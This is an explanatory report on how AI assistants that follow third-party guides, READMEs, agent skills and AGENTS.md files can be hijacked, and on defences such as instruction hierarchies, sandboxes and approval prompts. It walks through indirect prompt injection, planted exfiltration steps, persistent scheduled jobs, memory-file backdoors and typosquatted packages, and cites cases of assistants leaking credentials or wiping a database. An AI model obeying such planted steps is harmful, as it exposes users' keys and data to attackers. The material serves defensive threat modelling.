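# Threats to AI assistants that follow third-party guides, and the controls proposed against them

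## What happens when an AI assistant follows a guide written by someone else?

An AI assistant is a language model that can act through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a file system. People ask assistants to install, configure, repair or migrate software, and the assistants often work from instructions that someone else published. An operational guide, or guide, is a document containing such instructions, and its publisher is the person or organisation that writes or distributes it. The runtime is the software between the model and the machine that supplies the model with text, runs its tools and enforces permissions.

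NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the more common word "agent" for such a system, meaning software that prompts a model, acts on the output (for instance by calling a function) and feeds the result into the next prompt. Because of that loop, whatever the assistant reads can influence what it does next. An outsider who writes a guide could therefore reach the user's files, passwords and network connection through the assistant, without ever touching the machine.

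### The forms a guide takes

The plainest form is the setup guide, a page of steps on the publisher's website. It reaches the model when the user pastes in the text or a link, or when the assistant finds the page by searching. Setup steps also travel in PDFs, copied issue comments, terminal output and screenshots, as snapsynapse, in *Your AI agent reads setup guides you can't fully see*, points out. (The same developer wrote GuideCheck, a proposed standard for such guides, and so has a stake in the problem.)

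A README is a software project's introductory file and commonly contains the installation steps. The assistant reads it from the downloaded project or from a hosting site such as GitHub. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied READMEs as a means of stealing data and found that assistants also follow the links inside them. The instructions an assistant acts on may therefore come from a file several links away from the one the user named.

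An agent skill is a folder with an instruction file, usually SKILL.md, that an assistant loads to learn a task. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025. Several dozen products now support it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) explains that the assistant loads a skill's text in stages. At startup, the runtime puts the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. If the model judges a skill relevant to the user's request, it reads all of SKILL.md. It reads any other files only when needed. In Anthropic's example, a skill for PDF documents, these files include a page on filling in forms and a small program that extracts form fields. The assistant can run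 that program without reading it. Li and colleagues note that the model then sees only the program's output, not anything else the program did on the disk or the network.

Users install skills with a single command from a registry (a public catalogue of packages) or copy them from a code repository. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes another route, in which a server that the assistant consults delivers skill text during a session.

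Coding assistants automatically load project instruction files from the project folder, so the developer does not need to install them. The maintainers of one such format, AGENTS.md, call it a "README for agents" and say more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. The Agentic AI Foundation, which stewards the format, notes that the model reads the file on every turn, whether or not the task needs it. If the file lists test commands, the assistant will try to run them before it finishes. If several such files conflict, the assistant follows the one nearest to the file being edited, but an explicit request from the user overrides them all. Automatic loading is convenient when the developer's own team wrote the file, but when the developer opens a project downloaded from a stranger, the assistant takes its standing instructions from the stranger.

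An llms.txt file only points to documentation. An assistant may well find a setup guide through it, but the steps the assistant then carries out are in the guide. In */llms.txt*, Howard (2024) proposed it as a file on a website that outlines, with links, what a model may want to retrieve, and in *The /llms.txt file, v2* he reports that thousands of sites now publish one. Unlike robots.txt, with which specification.website's */llms.txt* contrasts it, the file neither grants nor withholds access to anything.

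### One guide, from publisher to action

In a fictional example, a developer asks an AI assistant to install a log viewer to make a web service's logs easier to read, and gives it the address of a six-step guide on the publisher's site. The assistant runs in a terminal on the developer's work laptop, under the developer's account and outside any sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and network addresses an assistant can reach). The runtime allows low-risk actions and prompts the developer to approve or reject the rest.

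| Step in the guide | What the assistant does | What comes in, or stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the version | Runs a command to see whether an older copy of the viewer is present | The command's output |
| 2. Download a package | Fetches the viewer from a registry and installs it | Code that the assistant has probably not read |
| 3. Edit a configuration file | Changes a settings file so that the viewer can find the logs | A lasting change to the developer's files |
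| 4. Read an error log | Looks for faults after a trial run | Text from programs, and from anyone whose data those programs recorded |
| 5. Open a linked troubleshooting page | Follows a link in the guide | More instructions, from whoever controls that address |
| 6. Start a background service | Sets the viewer running continuously | A program that goes on running after the session ends |

The publisher writes these steps and puts them on a web server. Anyone who can edit the page can change them later, and the developer has no particular reason to know that they have changed.

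The developer may or may not read the page first. In the pattern snapsynapse describes, the developer skims it in a browser, finds it reasonable and approves it. The page may also contain text that the browser does not show but the model receives. The assistant then acts on a different document from the one the developer approved.

Next, the runtime fetches the page and adds its text to the model's context window, the text the model can work from at any one moment. The window already contains the system prompt, the developer's request and the results of earlier actions. The model then writes its next action as a tool call, a request in a fixed format to, for example, run a command or open an address. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the context window. This cycle, which Kao and colleagues describe as observe, reason and act, repeats until the six steps are complete.

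Every command in the cycle runs with the developer's privileges. Yang and colleagues conclude that any third-party content that steers the assistant gains those privileges too. The runtime's approval prompts are a partial check, because many products approve low-risk actions automatically and a step can be harmful without looking risky.

Assistants trust some of the text they meet while following a guide more than the rest. In one test from *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), a program's error message contained a planted suggestion to install a package, much like something step 4 might turn up. Every assistant tested treated the suggestion as suspicious. The same models were less suspicious when installation directions came from a project's own requirements file or README. They therefore distinguish between sources to some extent, which helps an attacker who writes the guide,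 because it is the kind of source they tend to trust.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the wishes of the person it works for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the term to 2022. In a direct injection, the model's own user types something to get round the rules that the service's developer set. In an indirect injection, a third party plants the text in material that the model reads, and NIST observes that the user is often the one harmed. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview, which the model follows.

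Hostile guides are mostly a form of indirect prompt injection, but the distinction between direct and indirect isn't always clear. When a developer pastes a guide into the chat, for example, the model receives an outsider's words as part of the user's own message.

A database can avoid a similar problem by receiving a command and the values that go into it through separate channels, so a customer's name can never be run as a command, whatever it contains. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from data.

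Runtimes use role tags to mark each part of the sequence as system text, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. Each role has a rank, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. System text outranks the user, and the model should treat tool output, which includes web pages, as information and never as commands. But the models they examined did not reliably follow the tags. Ye et al. trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role it was assigning to a passage. They found that the models assigned injected text to the role whose style it imitated, whatever its tag. Attacks were more likely to succeed when this confusion was stronger.

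They ran their main attack on six OpenAI models from 2025, and newer models may track the tags better. David C makes a more general argument. He grants that training a model to prioritize instructions, or marking which passages are data, can lower the odds of a successful injection, but he says these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself does not make. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate the problem the way database engineers can eliminate SQL injection.

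Guides add a difficulty that CVs do not have. A model that scores CVs can safely follow a simple rule, which is to carry out no instruction found in one. The same rule would make a setup guide useless, because a guide consists of instructions and the user has asked for them to be carried out. Li and colleagues make this point about skills: SKILL.md has no boundary between directions and data on which a defence could rely. Had someone added a seventh step to the log viewer's guide, one that copies a file of passwords to a "backup" address, it would have come in on the same page as the other six and in the same tone. Kao and colleagues call this the Trusted Executor Dilemma. (Whether even the honest six bind the assistant, or merely advise it, is in dispute.)

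David C suggests treating the model as a "confusable deputy", a privileged component that someone without its privileges can persuade to act for them. On that view, an injection could do as much damage as an attacker could with direct access to the same tools. Estimating that damage for the log viewer requires listing what those tools can reach and who might want it.

### The parts of a threat model

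A threat model is a structured description of a system, what could go wrong with it and what its owners plan to do about it. The *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body W3C, defines most of a threat model's parts. W3C's security group endorses the draft and W3C itself does not, but the definitions are conventional and mostly follow NIST's.

*Assets* are the things of value to the people concerned. W3C includes credentials and data, and also less tangible goods such as availability, privacy and reputation. For the log viewer, the assets begin with what the assistant can reach from the developer's account:

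- the developer's documents and source code, including the employer's;
- SSH keys, which log the developer in to other machines, along with cloud credentials and the tokens for publishing packages;
- environment variables, in which programs often keep passwords;
- the terminal, and through it the power to install programs and to set up scheduled jobs or services that outlast the session;
- instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where a changed line would steer later sessions too;
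- the outbound network connection, over which any of this can leave.

Li and colleagues mention a July 2026 campaign that stole SSH keys, cloud credentials and package-manager tokens from developers' machines. In several test tasks from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), an assistant follows a README and runs its setup script without reviewing the code. Some of those scripts send keys, credentials and environment variables to an outside server. Another installs a scheduled job, disguised as a health monitor, that gives the attacker lasting remote access.

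The runtime determines how much of the list is within reach. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's programming interface but with the user's full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding assistant. Li and colleagues add that Claude Code now offers optional isolation.

An *adversary* is anyone who might attack the assets, and a threat model describes what adversaries can and cannot do. Li and colleagues assume an adversary who can publish under any name, change a skill after people have installed it and control what a web address returns. This adversary cannot alter the model, break encryption, force anyone to install a particular skill or get into the machine by other means. These limits keep the analysis on attacks that work through a guide, since an attacker who already controls the laptop doesn't need one.

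*Entry points* are the places where an adversary's text or code can get in. The log viewer's guide has at least four: the guide page, the package in step 2, the error log in step 4 and the linked page in step 5.

A *trust boundary* is a point where text or data passes from a party with less authority to one with more. W3C advises analysts to draw these boundaries on the system diagram because threats often appear where something crosses them. In the example, the publisher's page crosses one when it enters the model's context beside the developer's request. The model's tool call crosses another when it becomes a command under the developer's account. A runtime can police only the second of these crossings without interpreting prose.

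*Assumptions* are the conditions that must hold for the analysis to be right. The developer in the example assumes that the publisher still controls its own website, that the package in the registry is the one the guide means, and that the page the assistant fetches matches the page in the browser. W3C recommends asking, for each assumption, what threat appears if it fails. Li and colleagues single out a further assumption behind skills, that a user's one-time approval at installation covers every later use, even after the skill's text has changed.

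*Remaining risk* is what can still go wrong once the responses are in place. W3C says a response can eliminate a threat, reduce it, transfer responsibility for it or accept it, and asks for any remaining risk to be recorded. Suppose the developer moves the assistant and the viewer into a sandbox that can see only the log folder, the viewer's settings and the package registry. A hostile package could no longer reach the SSH keys, but it could still read and falsify the logs, which may hold customers' data. The service from step 6 would let it keep doing so indefinitely.

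## What authority should an outsider's guide have?

The usual defence against prompt injection is to treat outside text as information and give its instructions no authority. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, which is advice for developers, recommends designs in which untrusted data never directly drives what the assistant does. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, part of the documentation for a self-hosted assistant, lists red flags in the text an assistant reads, starting with a request to read a file or web address and do exactly what it says.

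That is also almost exactly what a user asks for when giving an assistant a setup guide. The defence would make any guide useless if applied strictly, so the developer's request must give the log viewer's guide some authority, though how much is an open question.

### The argument in premises

The difficulty rests on three premises:

1. The user delegates a task to the assistant and tells it to work from a guide.
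2. The guide supplies the steps, which the user has not specified separately.
3. A harmful step can have the same form as a legitimate one.

If all three hold, the assistant can't tell from a step's source or wording whether to carry it out, because good and bad steps can appear on the same page and read alike.

Premise 1 clearly holds for the log viewer, since the developer typed the request and supplied the address. But the developer delegated the installation of a log viewer, not whatever the page might contain. The delegation is also weaker when the user has less say in choosing the guide. If the developer had asked only for "a log viewer", the assistant would have picked the guide itself, and publishers can influence that choice. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, took popular skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, and reworded their descriptions to appeal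 to a model. They then offered four models both versions for the same task. The two versions worked identically, but the models chose the reworded one in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with about half if they had no preference.

Premise 2 mostly holds too. The developer wants a guide because they don't know which package to install or which setting points the viewer at the logs. The premise is weaker for well-known software, because a model was probably trained on many examples of the installation and could do steps 1 and 2 without the guide. It would still need the guide for anything that has changed since then.

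Premise 3 creates the danger. Whether the guide is honest or hostile, step 2 names a package and tells the assistant to install it. Step 6 starts a program that keeps running after the session, which is also what an attacker who wants lasting access would do. Kao and colleagues presented the same instruction to steal a private file as a security backup, as a file for the team to share and as company policy. They point out that an assistant reads a README in the middle of a well-defined task, so any instruction in the file appears relevant to that task. Looking for anomalies doesn't help much either, because the text is well formed and plausible.

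Premise 3 is only that harmful steps *can* look legitimate. Some are obviously suspicious, such as an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication during a routine update. Source and wording are also useful evidence, even when they aren't conclusive. For example, a step in the publisher's own guide is more likely to be legitimate than one in an anonymous comment below it. The argument therefore defeats rules based only on source or wording, but not rules that also consider what a step does, which data it touches and where the data goes.

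### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which only OpenAI sets, rank highest, followed by system, developer and user instructions, and then by defaults that context can override. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority, and the model must treat any instructions in them as information. This is a root rule, so developers and users cannot cancel it, but they can delegate authority to a particular source by saying so in unquoted text.

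"Follow this guide" is a delegation of that kind. OpenAI also recognises delegation that nobody states. Someone who asks a coding assistant to build a feature expects it to respect the project's AGENTS.md and README files and any relevant code comments. For instructions found in tool outputs, the model should use its judgement along these lines:

- ignore those that are clearly unrelated to the task;
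- follow those that are clearly intended and low risk;
- ask the user about those that may be intended but could have serious side effects;
- otherwise proceed on a best guess, and state the assumption prominently.

The source also affects the judgement. According to OpenAI, an AGENTS.md file in the current folder is probably more trustworthy than a stray text file in the downloads folder, and a random web page deserves no trust. The log viewer's guide falls between these cases because it is a web page, but one the user chose.

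The closest worked example in the Model Spec concerns a company wiki. A user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions there, but an attacker has altered the page, which now mixes ordinary policy updates with directives to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. In the response OpenAI approves, the assistant points out the suspicious directives, warns that someone may have compromised the page and asks for confirmation before changing anything. Even an explicit delegation to a normally trustworthy source, then, does not cover steps the user is unlikely to want. (This is an easy case, since the planted steps are of the sort that give themselves away.)

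In another example, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it, but the article ends with a request to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger. Although the article appears in the user's own message without quotation marks, OpenAI wants the model to work out where it begins and treat it as a quotation. The assistant should write the summary and ask the user about the other request.

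The default rule predates these exceptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, from 2024, quotes it in nearly the same words. OpenAI added qualifications as its products began to act for their users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 revision added principles on how far an assistant may act alone and on limiting side effects. The October revision clarified that relevant tool outputs may carry implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The notes for December 2025 and August 2026 list no further change to delegation, though both mention small edits without describing them.

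A runtime can undermine this scheme by how it labels files. Daniel Vaughan's *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap* (2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, inserts each AGENTS.md file as a separate user message. Files that the assistant opens itself arrive as tool outputs, which rank lowest. An instruction from a stranger's project can therefore rank as high as the user's own if it is in AGENTS.md rather than in a file the assistant opens.

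*Claude's Constitution*, a statement of intended values and behaviour that Anthropic uses in training, generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It describes helpfulness as giving appropriate trust and weight to different parties, and names three "principals" whom Claude serves: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the users. A guide's publisher is not among them, so any authority the guide has must come from the person who asked for it. Anthropic also distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and wants Claude to attend to people's deeper interests and intentions. The log viewer's user presumably has an interest in keeping their SSH keys private, whether or not they mentioned it.

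Anthropic acknowledges that rules are more predictable than judgement and make a model harder to manipulate. It thinks they make most sense when errors would do severe harm, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when the lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. A hostile guide can meet all three conditions. A publisher who knows that the model weighs reasons can easily add a justification next to a harmful step. Judgement is well suited to handling a mistake in an honest guide, but a step that sends credentials off the machine is a better candidate for a firm rule by Anthropic's criteria.

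### Training a model to rank instructions

Instruction-hierarchy training uses examples to try to teach a model to follow a ranking of instructions, because publishing the ranking isn't enough. The trainers write conversations that contain instructions of different ranks, and decide in advance which should prevail. In some conversations, the instructions are compatible. If the system text asks for replies in French and the user asks for a summary, the right answer is a summary in French. In others, the instructions conflict. If a web page tells the model to drop the summary and advertise a product, the trainers steer the model towards the answer it would have given without that line. Over many such examples, the model should learn to go by an instruction's rank and not by how forcefully it is worded.

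OpenAI introduced its version of the method in 2024. The Verge's *OpenAI’s latest model will block the ‘ignore all previous instructions’ loophole* reported that OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini, a small model released that year. A trainer can easily label the trick in the headline, because the planted instruction openly contradicts one with higher authority. Commands inside an email that the user wants summarised are nearly as easy to label, because summarising the email doesn't require following them.

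Guides are harder to label. If the trainers mark every instruction in a tool output as one to ignore, the model learns not to follow guides. If they make an exception for steps that belong to the user's task, the model has to recognise such steps, and an attacker can write steps that resemble them. A deeper problem would remain even with better training on the ranking, because a hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, and a hostile step need not conflict with anything the user has said. The developer in the example never told the assistant not to install a second package or send a file to the publisher.

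More recent work shows that models do not apply the ranking reliably even where it gives a clear answer. One reason is that models assign text to a role by its style, as Ye and colleagues found. Daniel Vaughan's *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) reports a diagnostic study by Kariyappa and Suh in which reasoning models also sometimes failed in this way, although they work through a problem in writing before they answer.

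OpenAI writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the Spec or teach unintended behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. OpenAI says that deliberative alignment, a technique that trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers, helps but is not a complete solution.

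TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, showed improved resistance to direct prompt injection in OpenAI's tests. Hostile guides are mostly a form of indirect injection, however, so this result is little evidence that the model resists them better.

### Three answers, tested on a log upload

Suppose the log viewer's guide had one more step after the trial run: upload the diagnostic logs to a support address so that the publisher can check the installation. Software companies do ask for logs when they help customers, so this may be an ordinary support request. It may also be a way to collect customers' data, along with any passwords that programs have written into the logs, and the step could be worded identically in both cases.

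**The assistant should obey whatever serves the user's stated goal.** This rule fits the way people delegate. The developer wants readable logs, so the assistant carries out the steps that help produce them and ignores the rest. The rule stops an injected request to search the developer's email, which has nothing to do with logs. The upload is harder to stop because the guide's author says the publisher will use the logs to check that the viewer works, and an assistant that accepts this reason will send them.

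An example in the Model Spec shows the weakness. A user wants to know whether they qualify for a tax credit, and the assistant finds a web page that offers an instant check if the assistant puts the user's Social Security number and income into a web address. Sending the data would serve the user's stated goal exactly, but OpenAI counts it as a violation and has the assistant look for a more legitimate way to answer the question.

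A stricter version would allow only the steps that the goal *requires*. The assistant would skip the upload, since the viewer can presumably run without it. But it would also skip the backup of the old configuration file before step 3, which the viewer doesn't need but most users would want. The stricter version therefore protects the logs but drops precautions that a careful publisher included.

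**The assistant can treat the guide as advice and make its own plan.** It first works out what installing a log viewer involves, then consults the guide for details such as the package name. If the guide includes a step to upload logs, that step would probably not be in the assistant's plan, so the assistant would leave it out or ask about it. Anthropic's preference for judgement over checklists is somewhat similar to this approach, and some system designs enforce a separation between planning and untrusted data.

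Its main weakness is that the assistant needs a guide most when it knows little about the program. If the program is obscure or has recently changed, the "independent" plan may just paraphrase the guide, including the upload. Even a sound plan takes its details from the publisher, so a malicious package name could end up in step 2. Honest guides also contain odd-looking instructions for good reasons, such as an unusual order of steps or an old version of a package. An assistant that changes these without telling the user may break the installation while the user believes it followed the guide. The risk of omitting the upload depends on the task. If the developer had already asked the publisher for help with a fault, the publisher would need the logs.

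**A guide's authority could depend on its publisher and on how much damage each step could do.** On this view, the assistant can follow almost any publisher's instruction to check the installed version, because a mistake there would do little harm. Changing a settings file requires more trust in the publisher, or a backup. Sending private data to an outside address requires the user's agreement in nearly every case.

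OpenAI's rules come closest to this answer. They count any request containing sensitive user data as a side effect, even one that only opens a web address. Under these rules, the model should also consider whether the destination is reliable and whether the task needs the information requested. The upload raises both doubts. It is also irreversible, because nobody can recall logs once someone else has a copy. The assistant should therefore finish the installation but ask before uploading the logs. TechRepublic similarly recommends keeping human approval mandatory for data exports in general.

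This answer also has drawbacks. The assistant has to know who published a guide before it can judge the publisher, and the altered wiki shows that someone else may have written the text at a familiar address. Assistants will interrupt guides from honest but little-known publishers more often than guides from large companies. Judging damage step by step can miss harm that builds up, as when one step gathers files into a folder and a later one shares the folder. Questions also take up the user's attention. OpenAI itself warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to confirm everything automatically, in which case they would approve the upload without considering it.

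The third answer still seems best, mainly because of its second half. A hostile publisher can imitate a trusted one and make any step sound relevant, but has more trouble hiding that data is about to leave the machine, although this is easier if the upload happens inside a program that the assistant runs without reading. An independent plan is still a useful supplement where the assistant knows the software, because the steps that appear in the guide but not in the plan are the ones to examine first.

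The assistant cannot determine from any of this whether the upload is support practice or theft. That depends partly on who controls the support address, which the assistant may be able to investigate, and partly on whether the developer wants the publisher's help and is entitled to share customers' data to get it. The assistant cannot learn the latter from the guide, so a useful request for approval would list the files, their destination and the kinds of data they contain, and mention that the viewer already works without the upload.

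## Who could turn a guide against its user, and how?

It matters who controls the whole guide, not just the support address, because the publisher is rarely the only person who can change what the assistant reads or installs. Someone who steals the publisher's password can do so, as can a stranger whose text ends up in the error log.

A useful way to sort these people is by how much control each has. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes between making arbitrary changes to something, contributing to it and influencing it. Control usually weakens as it passes from one part of a system to the next. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker can rewrite the description of a tool that a model uses. The attacker controls that description completely but only contributes to the model's input, and so can only influence the output.

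The same reasoning applies to the log viewer. Someone who controls the guide page can write all six steps but still needs the model to carry them out. Someone who controls the package in step 2 needs the model only to install it, after which their code runs without the model's cooperation. An attacker who can choose will therefore often prefer to use the guide's text to get code onto the machine.

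### The people who can change what the assistant reads

A hostile publisher writes the guide and everything bundled with it. Any part of a skill, from its description to its reference files, can hold something harmful, according to *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026). Publishing on ClawHub once required only a SKILL.md file and a week-old GitHub account, according to *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a list of risks from the security non-profit OWASP. The publisher can also divide the harm among several skills, so a reviewer who looks at one skill at a time may find nothing wrong. In *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), the attacker controls at least two skills on the same assistant, perhaps by offering them as a suite under one brand, and an ordinary request triggers the harmful combination.

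An impersonator controls only a copy, so they have to divert people from the original. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* mentions look-alike domains, misspelt package names, fake documentation sites and cloned repositories with altered installation instructions. Skills make this easier because their names aren't tied to a publisher and anyone can call a skill "official", as *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* points out. Whether anyone enforces such labels depends on the marketplace. The impersonator may not need a misspelt name. In one of OWASP's scenarios, someone publishes a Google Workspace integration before Google does and gets the users who search for it.

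A contributor controls one edit, and only if a maintainer accepts it. Bagmar and Saraf, in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, assume an attacker who changes nothing but documentation. The edit directs the assistant to a package with the wrong name, from the wrong source or in a vulnerable version, so the project itself contains no malicious code for a reviewer to find. They say that projects often merge documentation changes automatically, and that reviewers regard an additional package source as normal. (Their experiments used projects that already contained the bad instructions, so they did not measure how often maintainers would accept such an edit.)

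An insider can make the same edit more easily. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) ranks insiders as having the most access and being the hardest to detect of four kinds of adversary. The other three are malicious authors, compromised registries and attackers who poison a dependency.

Someone who steals the publisher's account gains control of the guide, along with the publisher's reputation and existing users. If assistants update automatically, the thief's next version reaches them without anyone deciding to install it. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) groups account theft with impersonating a maintainer, but the two need different defences. A careful user can spot an impersonator's look-alike domain, but checking the domain doesn't help when the thief publishes from the real one. The signature will also be valid if the thief has the signing key.

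Whoever controls the web host, domain or registry can alter a guide after the publisher uploads it. This could be a dishonest operator, an intruder with an administrator's credentials, or the new owner of a domain the publisher let lapse. An intruder in a registry could change many publishers' guides at once. Signatures help if the runtime checks them against a key it obtained elsewhere, but publishers don't always sign what users install. Apache Magpie (2026) is a collection of agent skills for people who maintain open-source projects. Its maintainers say in their threat model that marketplace installations have no signature or hash check, although they sign the source release.

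The owner of a package that the guide installs is in a similar position, as are the owners of that package's dependencies. A dependency can carry harmful code even if the guide and the package itself are clean.

The outsider with the least control can write only into material that the assistant reads while following the guide. Apache Magpie's "malicious reporter" can put anything in an email to a project's security team but cannot see the team's private records or what the assistant is doing. The text can take effect later. In one of Magpie's scenarios, an assistant copies a report into the project's tracker, and a week later a different skill reads the tracker and acts on instructions that the first skill missed. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies source code comments and the output of a tampered test program as other places where such text can sit.

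### The honest publisher whose guide is wrong

Threat models usually describe attackers, but an honest mistake in a guide can also give an attacker control. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for a misspelling of the popular Python package tqdm that swaps two letters. The misspelt name exists in Python's public registry, and they found it in more than 960 files that list a project's requirements. The count is rough and includes copied projects, but presumably most of the people who wrote those files made a typing error. Whoever owns the misspelt package can run code on the machine of anyone who installs the requirements in those files.

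Bagmar and Saraf want every installation to satisfy three conditions: the package comes from a trusted source, it is the one the developer needs, and its version has no known unpatched vulnerability. A typing error breaks the second condition. A guide can break the third just by getting old, if someone later finds a vulnerability in the version it names.

Including honest mistakes also changes which controls look valuable. If a guide contains a mistake, a signature or a matching hash only confirms that the guide is genuine, whereas a check on the package, a sandbox or a backup can help whatever the publisher intended. In Apache Magpie's command checker, according to its documentation, "an injected instruction and an honest mistake are treated identically". Anyone who considers only attackers would therefore tend to overrate identity checks. They would probably also miss honest mistakes, which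 are the more common problem because most publishers are not attackers.

The two cases still need separate entries because an honest publisher won't try to evade a check and will usually correct the guide when someone reports the error. Apache Magpie sets a precedent by including a "negligent insider", a team member who means no harm but pastes confidential text into a public page, or loosens a security setting while debugging and forgets to restore it.

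### What an attacker could want

*PhantomSkill* (2026) sorts attackers' goals into credential theft, command execution, manipulation of the assistant, and destruction. These categories suit the paper's subject, malicious code hidden in a skill's scripts, but attackers can also use guides for less conspicuous goals.

*Stealing credentials or data.* OWASP gives the example of a weather skill that reads a file containing all the assistant's access keys. On its project page, OWASP adds that a skill is especially dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The assistant on the developer's laptop has all three.

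*Running code* is usually a means to one of the other goals. In *PhantomSkill*, the hidden code takes effect only when the attacker's chosen condition is met. Otherwise the skill does what it advertises, so a successful test by the user is weak evidence that it is safe.

*Making lasting changes.* A skill can create a scheduled job that remains after the skill is removed. It can also write text into the files where an assistant stores its memory and identity, which OWASP describes as a backdoor that survives uninstallation. The user then has to inspect those files as well as remove the skill.

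A guide may weaken security by widening the assistant's permissions, turning off a check, or steering the assistant towards insecure code. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) describes the third case, in which an attacker plants a project instruction file phrased as ordinary engineering conventions. The code works, so the developer may ship it, and the victims could be the developer's customers.

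An attacker can run up charges on the user's accounts, mine cryptocurrency on the user's machine or destroy data. OWASP describes a database skill with administrator credentials that wipes a production database after following an injected instruction.

*Steering the user to a product.* Publishers may legitimately recommend their own products, and it is hard to say exactly when a recommendation becomes an attack. It does when the assistant acts on it in a way the user would reject if they knew, for example by replacing a working free component with a trial version that later charges for use. Such a guide need not contain malware, so a malware scanner may find nothing. Steering can also start earlier, when the assistant chooses a guide, as with the reworded skill descriptions that Saha and colleagues tested.

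### What the published threat lists cover

OWASP has two similarly named lists. The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025) covers autonomous AI systems generally. The *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a separate project, covers skills and is more relevant to guides. Its June 2026 draft lists two risks as critical, four as high and four as medium.

OWASP's skills list is a good checklist, but it mixes attacks, such as "malicious skills" and "supply chain compromise", with missing defences, such as "weak isolation", "poor scanning" and "no governance". As a result, the same event can appear twice with different ratings. If an attacker takes over a trusted author's account and publishes a harmful version of a skill, the attack falls under both supply chain compromise, which OWASP rates as critical, and "update drift", which it rates as medium. Text that a skill reads while working has no entry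 of its own and comes up mainly as a way to exploit skills with too many permissions. An honest publisher's wrong instruction has no entry either, although update drift covers skills that users leave unpatched.

*Threat Model*, a document on skills, plugins and other agent extensions, comes closer to classifying threats by adversary. It names malicious publishers, compromised maintainers, compromised registries and social engineering (more a technique than an actor). It omits honest mistakes and outsiders who write into material the assistant reads. Unusually, it separates the six controls that exist from the six that are only planned. Enforcing permissions while a skill runs is only planned, so for now nothing in the system stops a skill from using the terminal after declaring that it won't.

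Apache Magpie has nearly the opposite coverage. It lists eight adversaries, and a table of inputs records who controls each one and whether to trust it, so it is the most useful of these models for assessing text from outsiders. But it explicitly offers no protection against a hostile skill from a third-party source that the project using Magpie has approved. Magpie relies on that project to review such skills and fix their versions. This is reasonable for a tool whose skills mostly come from one team, but it leaves users largely responsible for protecting themselves against a hostile publisher.

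Magpie also classifies web pages as untrusted data that can never serve as instructions, so the log viewer's guide would have no authority.

Microsoft's threat model covers impersonation in some detail. Its analysis of the toolkit follows STRIDE, a standard set of six threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit governs an assistant's tool calls but not the documents it reads. The toolkit could block a harmful step in a guide, but it could not correct a false belief the guide had given the assistant.

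Two other lists are more useful for understanding how an attack works than who is behind it. *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* sorts 19 methods by technique, including deception, code execution and concealment. Li and colleagues group their own 19 scenarios into three layers: how a malicious skill reaches users and gains their trust, what it does once active, and how its effects persist or spread to other assistants. They also record the strength of public evidence for each scenario, which helps readers tell documented attacks from plausible ones.

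Research papers often use much narrower threat models. *From Instructions to Exploits* considers only malicious publishers whose skills a defender can analyse before installation. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* considers a single planted file and measures only the code the assistant writes, not theft or destructive commands. These limits make the experiments manageable, but a good result against one adversary is weak evidence about the others.

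OWASP's skills list, the agent-extension model and Apache Magpie's model all lack an entry for steering users to a product. This may be because they draw heavily on software supply-chain security, where the usual concern is malware or stolen access. The gap matters more for guides because advice influences users' decisions.

### The threats in one table

| Who acts | Where it enters | What is at risk | Control aimed at it | Risk that remains |
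|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile publisher | The guide and anything bundled with it | Whatever the assistant can reach | Registry scanning; sandbox | Harm that resembles a normal step or stays within the sandbox's limits |
| Impersonator | A look-alike site, package or skill | Whatever the assistant can reach | Verified publisher names; signatures | Users who don't know the real publisher's name or key |
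| Contributor or insider | An accepted edit to a README or instruction file | Users of a trusted project | Review by a second person | Small edits that look routine |
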